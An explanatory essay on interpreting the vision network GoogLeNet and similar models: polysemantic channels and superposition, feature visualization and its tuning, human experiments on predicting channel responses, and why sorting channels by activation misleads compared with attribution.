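# Why sorting channels and grouping neurons only partly explain a vision model in words

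## What is inside a vision model, and what would explain it in words?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes an output from it, such as the class label "Labrador retriever". Training sets the millions of numerical weights that determine this output, and the weights mean nothing to a reader. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, therefore make pictures of what the parts respond to. For almost any unit in the network, they can collect the photographs that activate it most strongly, or optimise a synthetic image to activate it strongly. The pictures are often vivid but hard to describe. A viewer can feel sure of having understood one and still be unable to finish the sentence "this part of the network responds to ...". Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn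 that this feeling is weak evidence, because an evocative graphic can produce it whether or not the graphic is faithful to the network.

### A layer as a block of numbers

Much of the work on this problem uses the network GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it for the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, and passes it through 22 layers of learned weights.

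Each hidden layer, between the image and the final labels, turns the image into a block of numbers. Two axes of the block form a coarse grid over the image, and the third runs through the layer's channels. A channel is a learned detector that the network applies at every grid position. Each number in the block is an activation, the response of one detector at one position. In the layer that Szegedy and colleagues label inception (4d), and that later work calls "mixed4d", the grid is 14 by 14 and there are 528 channels, so one photograph produces 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 activations. That is about two-thirds as many numbers as the 150,528 in the photograph itself, but they record detector responses instead of pixel colours.

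A single cell of the block, one channel at one position, is a neuron, though many papers use "neuron" loosely for a whole channel. The 196 cells of one channel form a map of where in the image that detector responds, and the 528 cells at one position list everything the layer detects there. A researcher can also take a weighted combination of channels, say 0.6 times one channel plus 0.8 times another, and treat the sum as a unit. Such a combination is called a direction, and a single channel is the direction that puts all its weight on one detector. A basis is the set of units someone chooses for describing the layer.

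The channels are the obvious basis, and there is some reason to expect them to be a good one. GoogLeNet sets negative values to zero separately in each channel, which encourages training to line up features with channels but does not guarantee it. A feature here is a visual property that a channel or direction responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, admits that the term is hard to define, because limiting features to properties that people can articulate would exclude any feature that people do not understand.

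### Making the block meaningful and small

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, Distill, March 2018) combined the methods central to this subject into interactive displays. Others had studied these methods separately. They include feature visualization, which synthesises an image optimised to activate a unit, and attribution, which estimates how much a unit contributed to an output. The running example is a photograph of a Labrador retriever. The displays let a user see that certain channels respond to floppy ears, find where in the photograph they respond, and get an estimate of how much they add to the label "Labrador retriever".

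The article's first aim is to make activations meaningful. Readers learn nothing from being told that a numbered channel has a high activation, so the article replaces the number with a picture, in a display it calls a semantic dictionary. Its second aim is to keep the display "human-scale". Tens of thousands of neurons are far too many to look through, and even a few hundred channels can overwhelm a user, so the article also merges neurons that are active together into a handful of groups. The two aims conflict somewhat because, as the article acknowledges, every merger loses information.

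Neither aim is to explain the model in words. The article treats images as the natural symbols for what a vision model has learned and calls translation into words a "lossy operation". For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in its surroundings. The phrase "floppy ear" fits all of them but omits these differences. The article used GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, so success there is weak evidence about other networks.

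### Channels with more than one meaning

A picture can stand for a channel only if the channel responds to roughly the same thing from one image to the next. Many channels do not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a GoogLeNet channel that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. As far as anyone can tell, the three do not share some subtle property. The optimised images show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. A unit that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic.

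The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has channels by overlapping them. For example, suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, and the task requires three features: cat face, car front and dog snout. A cat face activates only A, a car front activates only B, and a dog snout activates both at 0.7. The next layer can compute a score for each feature by weighting A and B by that feature's pattern, adding them, subtracting 0.7 and replacing any negative result with zero.

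| Image contains | Channel A | Channel B | Cat score | Car score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dog snout | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Cat face and car front | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Two channels can carry three features without confusion as long as only one appears at a time. When a cat and a car appear together, the scores indicate a dog that is not there, and more strongly than they indicate the cat or the car. If cats and cars seldom appear together, this error is a small drawback compared with the benefit of a third feature. But it makes the channels harder to name, because channel A responds to cats and dogs, and channel B to cars and dogs. The feature "dog snout" is a direction that combines both channels, so it can't be found by inspecting channels one at a time.

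Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that such arrangements can arise from training alone. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions works better when features are rare, because rare features seldom interfere with one another.

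These are toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. There is at least one suggestive case in GoogLeNet, where Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer and saw the next layer spread the car feature over channels that mainly respond to dogs. They also point out that this kind of mixing makes a decision harder to trace through the network. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

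### Recognising, naming and explaining

Studying the pictures of a unit can give a person any of three abilities, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is recognising the pattern, which means being able to tell whether, or where, the unit will respond in a new image. Naming the pattern is harder, because other people must be able to use the name to pick out the pattern without having seen the pictures. Explaining a decision by the pattern means stating how the unit's response moves the network towards one label and away from another.

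Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, test recognition and naming with separate tasks. Some participants click on the place in a new image where they expect a feature to respond, while others write a short description of the feature. Models with higher average scores on one task tend to have higher average scores on the other, but some individual features are easy to locate and hard to describe.

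Colin and colleagues reprint a trial from an earlier experiment that shows how a person can pass a recognition test without being able to name what a unit responds to. The viewer sees images that strongly activate the unit and images that barely activate it, then chooses which of two new images activates it strongly. It is hard to say what the strong examples have in common, but the weak examples show that the unit is not a corn detector, and that is enough to choose correctly. Colin and colleagues include the trial as a criticism, because the viewer can succeed by knowing only what the unit does not respond to. Their clicking task removes that shortcut.

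Naming what a channel detects can also take time. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of channels in GoogLeNet's early layers. They eventually worked out that these channels respond where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other, as happens at the edge of an object against a blurred background. They called them high-low frequency detectors. The feature was simple once they had seen it, but ordinary English had no word for it.

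Researchers can test how well a unit's name explains its role by removing the unit from a trained network and measuring the damage. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing a unit that responds selectively to beds makes the network much worse at recognising bed-related classes, so the name is a good guide to the unit's role. But *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which reviews experiments of this type, reports that removing a unit selective for one class sometimes harms other classes instead. A person could therefore name a unit correctly and still be wrong about which decisions depend on it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports only a weak correlation, of about −0.22, between a unit's selectivity and the largest change in accuracy that its removal caused for any class. Some highly selective units were critical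 to a class, but many were unimportant.

### What an explanation in words has to do

An explanation in words is a short account that lets someone who has not seen the pictures predict how the feature, or the model, behaves in unseen cases. It also has to be true of the network's computation. An account can meet one of these three requirements and fail the others.

An explanation has to be short, because a printout of all 103,488 activations and the weights behind them would leave out nothing about the layer but wouldn't help anyone understand it. There may be no short account of everything a network does, though. Olah expects that explaining a network will be at least as hard as reconstructing a large computer program from its machine code, and warns against hoping for simple answers. It is more reasonable to hope for a brief phrase that describes one feature than for one that explains a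 decision.

Prediction is the easiest demand for experimenters to measure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, or to achieve some other practical goal. It treats a description of a unit as a hypothesis until the description has passed such a test. Even highly rated descriptions can do poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested sentences that GPT-4 had written about neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, and kept only the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4's own scoring rated as best explained. When a sentence implied that a neuron would be active, it was right 64% of the time, and the sentences predicted only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. These neurons process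 text, so the figures do not carry over to vision models, but the same method can be used there to catch descriptions that merely sound right.

An explanation can predict a unit's responses well and still be wrong. Fur-texture detectors and dog detectors respond to many of the same photographs, so the label "dog" may predict a fur detector's responses well but fail on a photograph of a fur coat. The usual remedy is intervention, which means changing the unit and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use an example from a language model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature they had labelled "Texas" with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The swap would probably have failed if the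 label had been wrong.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with a newer method in which one network turns an activation into English and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the text. A close match shows that the text carries enough information to identify the activation, but the text could still misdescribe what the activation does.

Interventions can push a network into states unlike anything in its training, where it may behave abnormally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training has covered the states those interventions produce.

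Olah and colleagues give unusually strong support for calling some of GoogLeNet's channels "curve detectors", with seven arguments. Images optimised to activate these channels show curves, and the photographs that activate them most contain curves at the expected angle. Drawn curves activate them as well as photographed ones do. When the researchers rotate an image, the response fades in one channel and rises in the next of the family. The incoming weights implement a procedure for finding curves, and later channels for circles and spirals use the result. When the researchers set the weights by hand to follow that procedure, the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. They still do not rule out that some rare other stimulus also activates the channels, even though curves are among the easiest visual features to put into words.

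## Do pictures of a channel let people predict its responses?

Few channels have as much evidence behind their names as GoogLeNet's curve detectors. For most, a researcher has only an optimised image and perhaps some top-activating photographs. Several experiments have measured how well people can predict a channel's responses from these pictures. People do clearly better than chance, and photographs help at least about as much as synthetic images, but they succeed partly by ruling out wrong answers.

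### Making a feature visualization

Training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualization does the reverse: the weights stay fixed while a computer adjusts the image. For a channel in mixed4d, the usual goal is to maximise the channel's average activation over its 196 positions:

maximise f(x) = (1/196) × Σ aᵢ(x)

Here x is the image, a list of 150,528 pixel values, and aᵢ(x) is the channel's activation at position i.

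The search usually starts from random noise. The computer passes the noise through the network and works out, for each pixel value, how fast f would rise if that value rose slightly. These 150,528 rates together make up the gradient, ∂f/∂x. The computer then moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises f, and repeats the process, often thousands of times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives each step as

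x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. If f rises at a rate of 2 as a pixel gets redder, and η is 0.01, the step adds 0.02 to that pixel's red value. The climb tends towards an image that no small change would improve. There may be better images elsewhere, so different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

On its own, this recipe gives poor results. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that it produces an image full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns that the network still responds to strongly. In high-frequency patterns, brightness and colour change over very short distances. Nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip or merge grid positions, which leaves a fine pattern in the gradient. The patterns also seem related to adversarial examples, which are images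 altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them.

Researchers therefore add constraints. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths the image. They can also shift, resize and rotate the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep raising the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert use shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes of scale of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees. With a penalty and random changes together, the goal becomes

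maximise (average of f(T(x)) over random changes T) − λR(x)

where R(x) is the penalty and λ is its weight. A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts of them come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### Do the constraints make the images intelligible?

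Researchers choose λ and the penalty largely by looking at the resulting pictures, since nothing about the channel determines either choice. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an essay with the same title as the 2017 article, points out that tuning happens at two levels. The computer adjusts pixels to raise the activation, and researchers adjust the procedure until the pictures make sense to them. The essay compares this to a scientist who keeps changing a statistical analysis until the result is significant. If researchers discard procedures that give unintelligible pictures, then an intelligible picture is weak evidence that the channel itself is intelligible. Researchers also can't safely dismiss the high-frequency patterns as noise, since nobody has shown that networks ignore such patterns in real photographs. Leavitt and Morcos similarly complain that inspecting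 pictures by eye can work like a Rorschach test and reinforce what the researcher already believes.

Bladon and Bent (2026) give an example of such choices in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. They optimised images for a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain, and set the weight of one penalty at the smallest value that visibly suppressed fine textures. Their main display has 35 images, five for each of seven regions. In the column for a region known to respond to faces, they replaced one image with the clearest face the procedure had produced. They disclose both choices and recommend selecting pictures by inspection, because the image with the highest activation is sometimes not the most recognisable. Even so, a face in that panel is partly a result of how the images were selected, as well as of the model.

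Tuning can't explain everything, though. Bladon and Bent used the same settings for all seven regions, and got small oriented edges for one region and eyes, noses and jaws for another. Shared settings might make every picture smoother, but they don't determine which picture contains eyes. For a region known to respond to places, the same settings gave only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to call scenes. So the objection weakens the inference from a legible picture to a legible channel more than it weakens the claim that two channels respond to different things.

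Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to state a trade-off exactly. Images that push activation as high as possible may look like nothing in the natural world, while images that stay close to ordinary photographs may reveal nothing about the feature. They fix an average activation and, among all collections of images that reach it, take the one closest to natural images. The probability of an image x in that collection is proportional to its natural probability times exp(βs(x)), where s(x) is its activation and β grows with the required average. This method replaces several ad hoc penalties with one explicit setting, the average activation, which researchers still have to choose. It also uses an image generator to represent natural images. Bladon and Bent avoided generators because a face in the picture may come from what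 the generator learned about faces.

The mildest reply to the tuning objection is that researchers should use these pictures only to suggest hypotheses, and then test those by other means. In an example from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, one optimised image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which pointed to fur texture instead. Photographs that activate the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Explainable Intelligent Systems accepts this exploratory use, provided readers remember that they are seeing the most intelligible facet of what a unit does.

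A bolder reply is that synthetic images show what causes a response, which photographs cannot do. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so the photographs that most activate a channel may not show which of the two it responds to. An optimised image starts as noise, and in principle the optimisation adds only what raises the activation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) argues that curves cause the channels it studies to respond, because running a detector "in reverse", by optimising an image to activate it, produces a curve.

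An optimised image activates its unit strongly, but photographs may activate the unit for different reasons. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the final layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a known class. The researchers optimised an image for a class such as "cat" and compared the activations it produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A synthetic image can differ from photographs in fine texture without misleading anyone, but some of these low-scoring layers respond to parts of objects, where one would expect a good picture of a cat to produce activations similar to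 those from a photograph. The test covered only final-layer units, so optimised images for channels in the middle of the network may match photographs better.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a unit's highest- and lowest-activating images guarantee very little about its other responses. For any rule that predicts responses from these images and any neural-network unit, there is another unit with exactly the same extremes for which the rule is wrong, on some image, by at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint would never give an error of more than half the range. This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for networks in general but leaves open how well people predict the responses of units in real networks.

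### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with human participants in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels throughout GoogLeNet. In the main task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that barely activated it. They also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

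In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images as examples, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no examples. They also answered several seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. The photographs were meant as a simple baseline. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs in the same layout. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

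These results count against the strongest version of the tuning objection. If the constraints had produced attractive pictures unrelated to the channel, people would have scored near 50%. Even with a single strongly activating synthetic image, and no weakly activating ones for contrast, they scored 64%, compared with 73% for a single photograph. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain responses to natural images.

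The researchers also chose every detail to make the task as easy as possible, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical score. They admit they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not tell how. Three participants gave a hint when they said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the causal reply in 2021 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that anyone who knows what causes a channel's response should be able to predict how it changes when part of the image is covered. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, one with a plain square placed where it reduced the activation most and the other with the square where it reduced it least. Participants had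 to pick the copy that activated the channel more. If synthetic images show that a channel responds to a dog's eye and not to the whole face, they should be especially useful in this task, because the viewer would know to choose the copy with the eye showing.

The experiment used 323 crowd workers and two of the authors. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images. It was between 66% and 67% with top-activating photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. With no examples, people scored 60%. They could reach that level by common sense, since always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. The two authors, who knew the task thoroughly, scored 69% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs.

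So synthetic images helped a little, but the results showed no sign of the special causal insight that supporters had claimed for them. The test is limited because a square of fixed size may be too coarse to separate an eye from the face around it, and because performance varied widely between channels. One channel, which apparently responded to yellow and black together, was easy, but people were near chance on others.

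In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether models larger and newer than GoogLeNet are easier to interpret. They might be, because a network with more channels might have less need to store several features in one. More than 1,900 people did Borowski's choice task, judging 767 units in nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The study also bears on the tuning objection, because researchers had developed the usual settings for feature visualization mainly on GoogLeNet. For the other models, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose the most important settings with an automatic procedure instead of by eye.

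People scored about 80% with photographs for all nine models, and lower with synthetic images. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two of the newest designs were slightly harder. The 80% holds only for test photographs at the extremes of a unit's range, and accuracy fell steeply when the activations were less extreme.

### Ruling out the wrong answer

In May 2026 Colin and colleagues measured how much process of elimination, as in the corn example, can inflate scores. They used the choice task for two models from the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. Such images give people almost no information about what the unit responds to. If the task measured only how well people understood the unit's pattern, they should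 have scored 50%.

Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials with 46 people). Both results are too far above 50% to be due to chance. The weak examples are the most likely reason they beat chance, since Borowski's participants scored close to chance when they had no examples.

This head start differs between the two models, so their original scores are hard to compare. ResNet-50 scored higher at first, 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when Colin and colleagues subtract each model's control score.

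| Model | Original score | Control score | Difference | Share of trials solved by recognition, on one assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points | 56.9% |

(Colin and colleagues give the second difference as 27 points; the rounded scores give 26.4.)

The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. The last column uses another, which assumes that the viewer recognises the pattern and answers correctly on a share k of trials, and does only as well as in the control on the rest. For ResNet-50, 83 = 100k + 60(1 − k), so k is 0.575. The same calculation gives 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. This correction is as reasonable as subtraction, because a model with a high control score has less room to improve. The control is therefore good reason to doubt the original ranking but only weak evidence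 for the reverse.

Most of the original success still holds. Real examples of what activates a unit raised people's accuracy by more than 20 points for both models, but people may not have found a pattern they could put into words. Someone who mistakes a fur detector for a dog detector will still correctly choose a spaniel over a cornfield. Someone else may match colours and textures by eye without thinking of any name. None of these experiments scored people on a description, so a correct choice is evidence of recognition at best.

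Wrong choices are more informative because they limit how often people could have stated the channel's pattern. In the easy version of the task, the two photographs come from opposite ends of the channel's range, so anyone who could state the pattern accurately should almost always pick the right one. Borowski and colleagues found that people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images. If people guessed whenever they couldn't state the pattern, they could have stated it in at most 64% of trials. With photographs the limit is 84%. The true figure is lower if people reached some of their correct answers by elimination, by matching colours or by misnaming the pattern.

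## What does sorting channels by strength of response show?

One photograph activates many channels at once, so even someone who understood every channel's picture would have to choose which pictures to look at. Sorting the channels by strength of response and starting with the strongest gives a quick idea of what the network detects in the photograph. However, the sorted list is a poor guide to which detections affected the decision, and its pictures can misrepresent weaker responses.

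### Building a semantic dictionary

Suppose a user wants to know what GoogLeNet detects at the dog's ear in the Labrador photograph. In advance, a computer makes one feature visualization for each of the 528 channels in mixed4d. It then runs the photograph through the network and reads the 528 activations at the grid position over the ear. It pairs each activation with its channel's visualization, sorts the pairs from strongest to weakest, and displays the first few as a semantic dictionary for that position.

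The pictures replace channel numbers, which are arbitrary because a second training run could give a similar detector a different number. Sorting puts the strongest of the 528 responses first, so the user doesn't have to look through them all. Each channel has the same picture at every position, so the user can compare the ear with the background. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the same comparison across layers shows edges in the earlier layers and object parts in the later ones.

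The picture, though, comes from pushing the channel's activation as high as possible, and contains nothing from the photograph. An ear detector gets the same picture whether its activation is 6 or 0.6. Showing the same picture for both assumes that the channel responds weakly to the same thing it responds strongly to.

### Ranking channels and ranking images

People use "sorting by activation" to mean either ranking the channels for one image, as in a semantic dictionary, or ranking images for one channel, as in a set of top-activating images. In this invented table, each number is a channel's average activation over a whole photograph.

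| Photograph | Ear channel | Fur channel | Grass channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador on a lawn | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Spaniel indoors | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Football pitch | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The ear channel has the highest value in the Labrador's row, but the Labrador has only the second-highest value in the ear channel's column, after the spaniel. In a collection of 50,000 photographs, thousands might activate the ear channel more than the Labrador does. The channel that responds most strongly to a photograph can therefore respond even more strongly to many others.

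Researchers usually rank channels to describe one photograph, but to work out what a channel means, they usually rank images by how strongly it responds to them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this by averaging each neuron's activation over all positions in an image ("neuron" here means a whole channel) and keeping the 20 images with the highest averages. A model that can process images and text is then given these 20, with heatmaps of where the neuron responded, and generates a description of the visual feature they share.

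### Strong responses and important ones

A strong response shows that a channel has detected something, but the network may make little use of it. To estimate how much a channel contributed to the label, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple form of attribution:

contribution = a × ∂y/∂a

Here a is the channel's activation and y is the network's score for "Labrador retriever". The gradient ∂y/∂a is the rate at which y rises with a. Five invented channels show how much the two rankings can differ.

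| Channel | Activation | Gradient | Contribution | Rank by activation | Rank by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fur | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Grass | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Snout | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Collar | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The snout channel contributes most, although it ranks fourth by activation. A display of the three most active channels would leave it out and include grass, which contributes nothing. The collar channel lowers the score. Unlike activation, attribution estimates how much each channel contributes to the score, but only approximately, because the gradient may change as the activation falls towards zero.

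One might expect training to give important channels large activations anyway. Nothing in a plain ReLU network requires this. In such a network, each channel computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's activations, plus a constant, and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiply the channel's incoming weights and its constant by ten, and the activation becomes ten times as large, because

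max(0, 10z) = 10 × max(0, z)

If we now divide the channel's outgoing weights by ten, each weight w becomes w/10. The next layer used to receive w × a and now receives (w/10) × 10a, which is the same number. Every later activation and every output therefore stays the same for any image.

This change raises the collar channel's activation from 1 to 10 and moves it from the bottom of the list to the top. Its gradient shrinks from −0.5 to −0.05, so its contribution is still −0.5. Two networks that give identical answers to every image can therefore have differently sorted lists, so raw magnitude can't measure importance. Attribution avoids this problem because the factor of ten cancels.

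Rescaling a channel changes how it compares with other channels but not how it ranks images, since multiplying all its activations by ten leaves their order unchanged. Dividing each activation by the highest value its channel reaches in some dataset would fix the arbitrary scale, and the list would then show which channels are unusually active. But the grass channel could still rank near the top without affecting the label.

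Semantic dictionaries are still useful to a user who only wants to know what the network detects. When *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* compares two possible labels for a photograph, it first selects channels by their attribution to those labels and then shows the pictures.

### What a short list leaves out

A display has room for only a few channels, whichever number determines their order. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns of a "long-tail of channels that slightly impact the output" and estimates that understanding them would take hours. It also suggests that a high-level overview can ignore channels with very little activity.

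Whether a display can safely leave out the small contributions depends on what they add up to. Suppose it shows ten channels that contribute 0.3 each, for a total of 3. If the other 518 channels contribute 0.01 each, they add 5.18, and the display has left out most of the explanation. If half of them contribute −0.01 instead, they cancel out and the user has lost little. The user can't tell from the pictures which is the case, but a display could at least report the total of the contributions it leaves out.

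Channels with an activation of zero contribute zero whatever their gradient, so they come low on either list, but their inactivity may matter. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, argue that a network may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of snouts that belong to other breeds. Suppose a spaniel-snout channel has a gradient of −0.9 for the label "Irish setter". On a photograph of a setter, its contribution is 0 × −0.9 = 0, the same as if the network made no use of spaniel snouts. Hesse and colleagues therefore also calculate the attribution for "Irish setter" on photographs of other breeds. On a photograph of a spaniel, the channel is active and its contribution is negative.

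Top-activating images also fail to show what suppresses a channel, because they contain as little of it as possible. Hesse and colleagues measured how strong this suppression can be. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. In the VGG19 network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. It fell to 0.94 when the patch came from the image regions that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Random patches lowered the activation much less, so the presence of a pasted patch does not by itself explain the drop.

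### How much of a channel's effect comes from its strongest images?

Sets of top-activating images also leave out nearly all the images to which a channel responds. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this matters in ResNet-50, using the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. They removed one channel at a time by setting its activation to zero, and recorded the change for each photograph in accuracy and in loss, a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answer. They expressed each change as a share of the network's total and averaged the two. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the channel and added up the sizes of the effects, whether helpful or harmful.

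| Photographs that most activate the channel | Share of all photographs | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% |

Photographs near the top matter more than average. The top 15 account for almost nine times the share they would have if all photographs counted equally, but they are so few that the other photographs account for 99.7% of the effect. Several popular methods for naming channels use only the top 15 or the top 100. The top half of the photographs accounts for 55% of the effect in the first layer, hardly more than an equal share, and 85% in the last group of layers.

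The measure may exaggerate the role of weak activations. Half of it is loss, which changes when the model's confidence shifts slightly, even if the label stays the same, and thousands of these small changes add up.

Oikarinen and Weng show that a channel's top images can misrepresent what it responds to, because weaker activations can come from different features rather than fainter versions of the same one. They divided each channel's range into eight equal bands and counted the classes of the photographs in each. Channel 136 in the last group of layers responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A semantic dictionary that illustrated this channel by its strongest response could therefore show snow beside a photograph of a dog. Another channel responds to different kinds of birds in different bands. Such changes in what a channel responds to may be one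 reason why people in the study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did much worse when the test photographs were less extreme. But these are individual examples, so they do not show how common the problem is.

### Describing each range separately

An obvious remedy is to describe strong and weak activations separately. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, did this for the last layer of a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. They used a dataset in which people had outlined and labelled the objects, parts and colours in each photograph. With a clustering algorithm, they divided each channel's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range, they then searched for the formula of up to three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", that best matched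 where those activations occurred.

The score for a match is the area that the formula and the activations share, divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if the activations cover 40 pixels, the labelled trees cover 60 and they share 25, the score for "tree" is 25 / (40 + 60 − 25) = 0.33. Average scores were 0.27 in the weakest range and 0.09 in the strongest. The higher scores don't show that people can understand weak activations better, because formulas in the weakest range were often as vague as "black OR blue OR grey", which covers a large part of almost any photograph.

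The search also produced such formulas for networks that had never been trained, so La Rosa and colleagues treat them as a sign that the search has found nothing specific. Among 128 randomly chosen channels, the search produced them for 93% of the weakest ranges, 37% of the next weakest and 1% or less of the other three. In the stronger ranges, many channels became more specific as the activation rose. One responded to streets in more and more particular settings. Other channels matched unrelated things in different ranges, such as one that matched windmills, closets and amusement parks.

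This gives some support to leaving the weakest responses off a list, since there may be no concept to report. But a response can affect the network's predictions even when the search finds no name for it. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in the weakest range, 9.7% of the predictions changed, compared with 11.6% to 13.8% for each of the other ranges.

Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. This can be consistent with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that the top images account for so little, because the 0.5% is a share of positions, not images. On a 14-by-14 grid, it averages about one position per image, so very strong activations can occur in many more images than the 15 or 100 that a naming method uses.

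La Rosa and colleagues also judged whether each channel's concepts were related. They cite an earlier estimate that 31% of channels respond to unrelated concepts in the highest range. Across all five ranges, they found that about 85% do. They warn that such judgements are subjective. Part of the increase is also expected, because five formulas contain up to 15 concepts, which gives more chances of a mismatch. The other 15% or so of channels had related concepts in every range, which makes them good candidates for a single picture or a short name.

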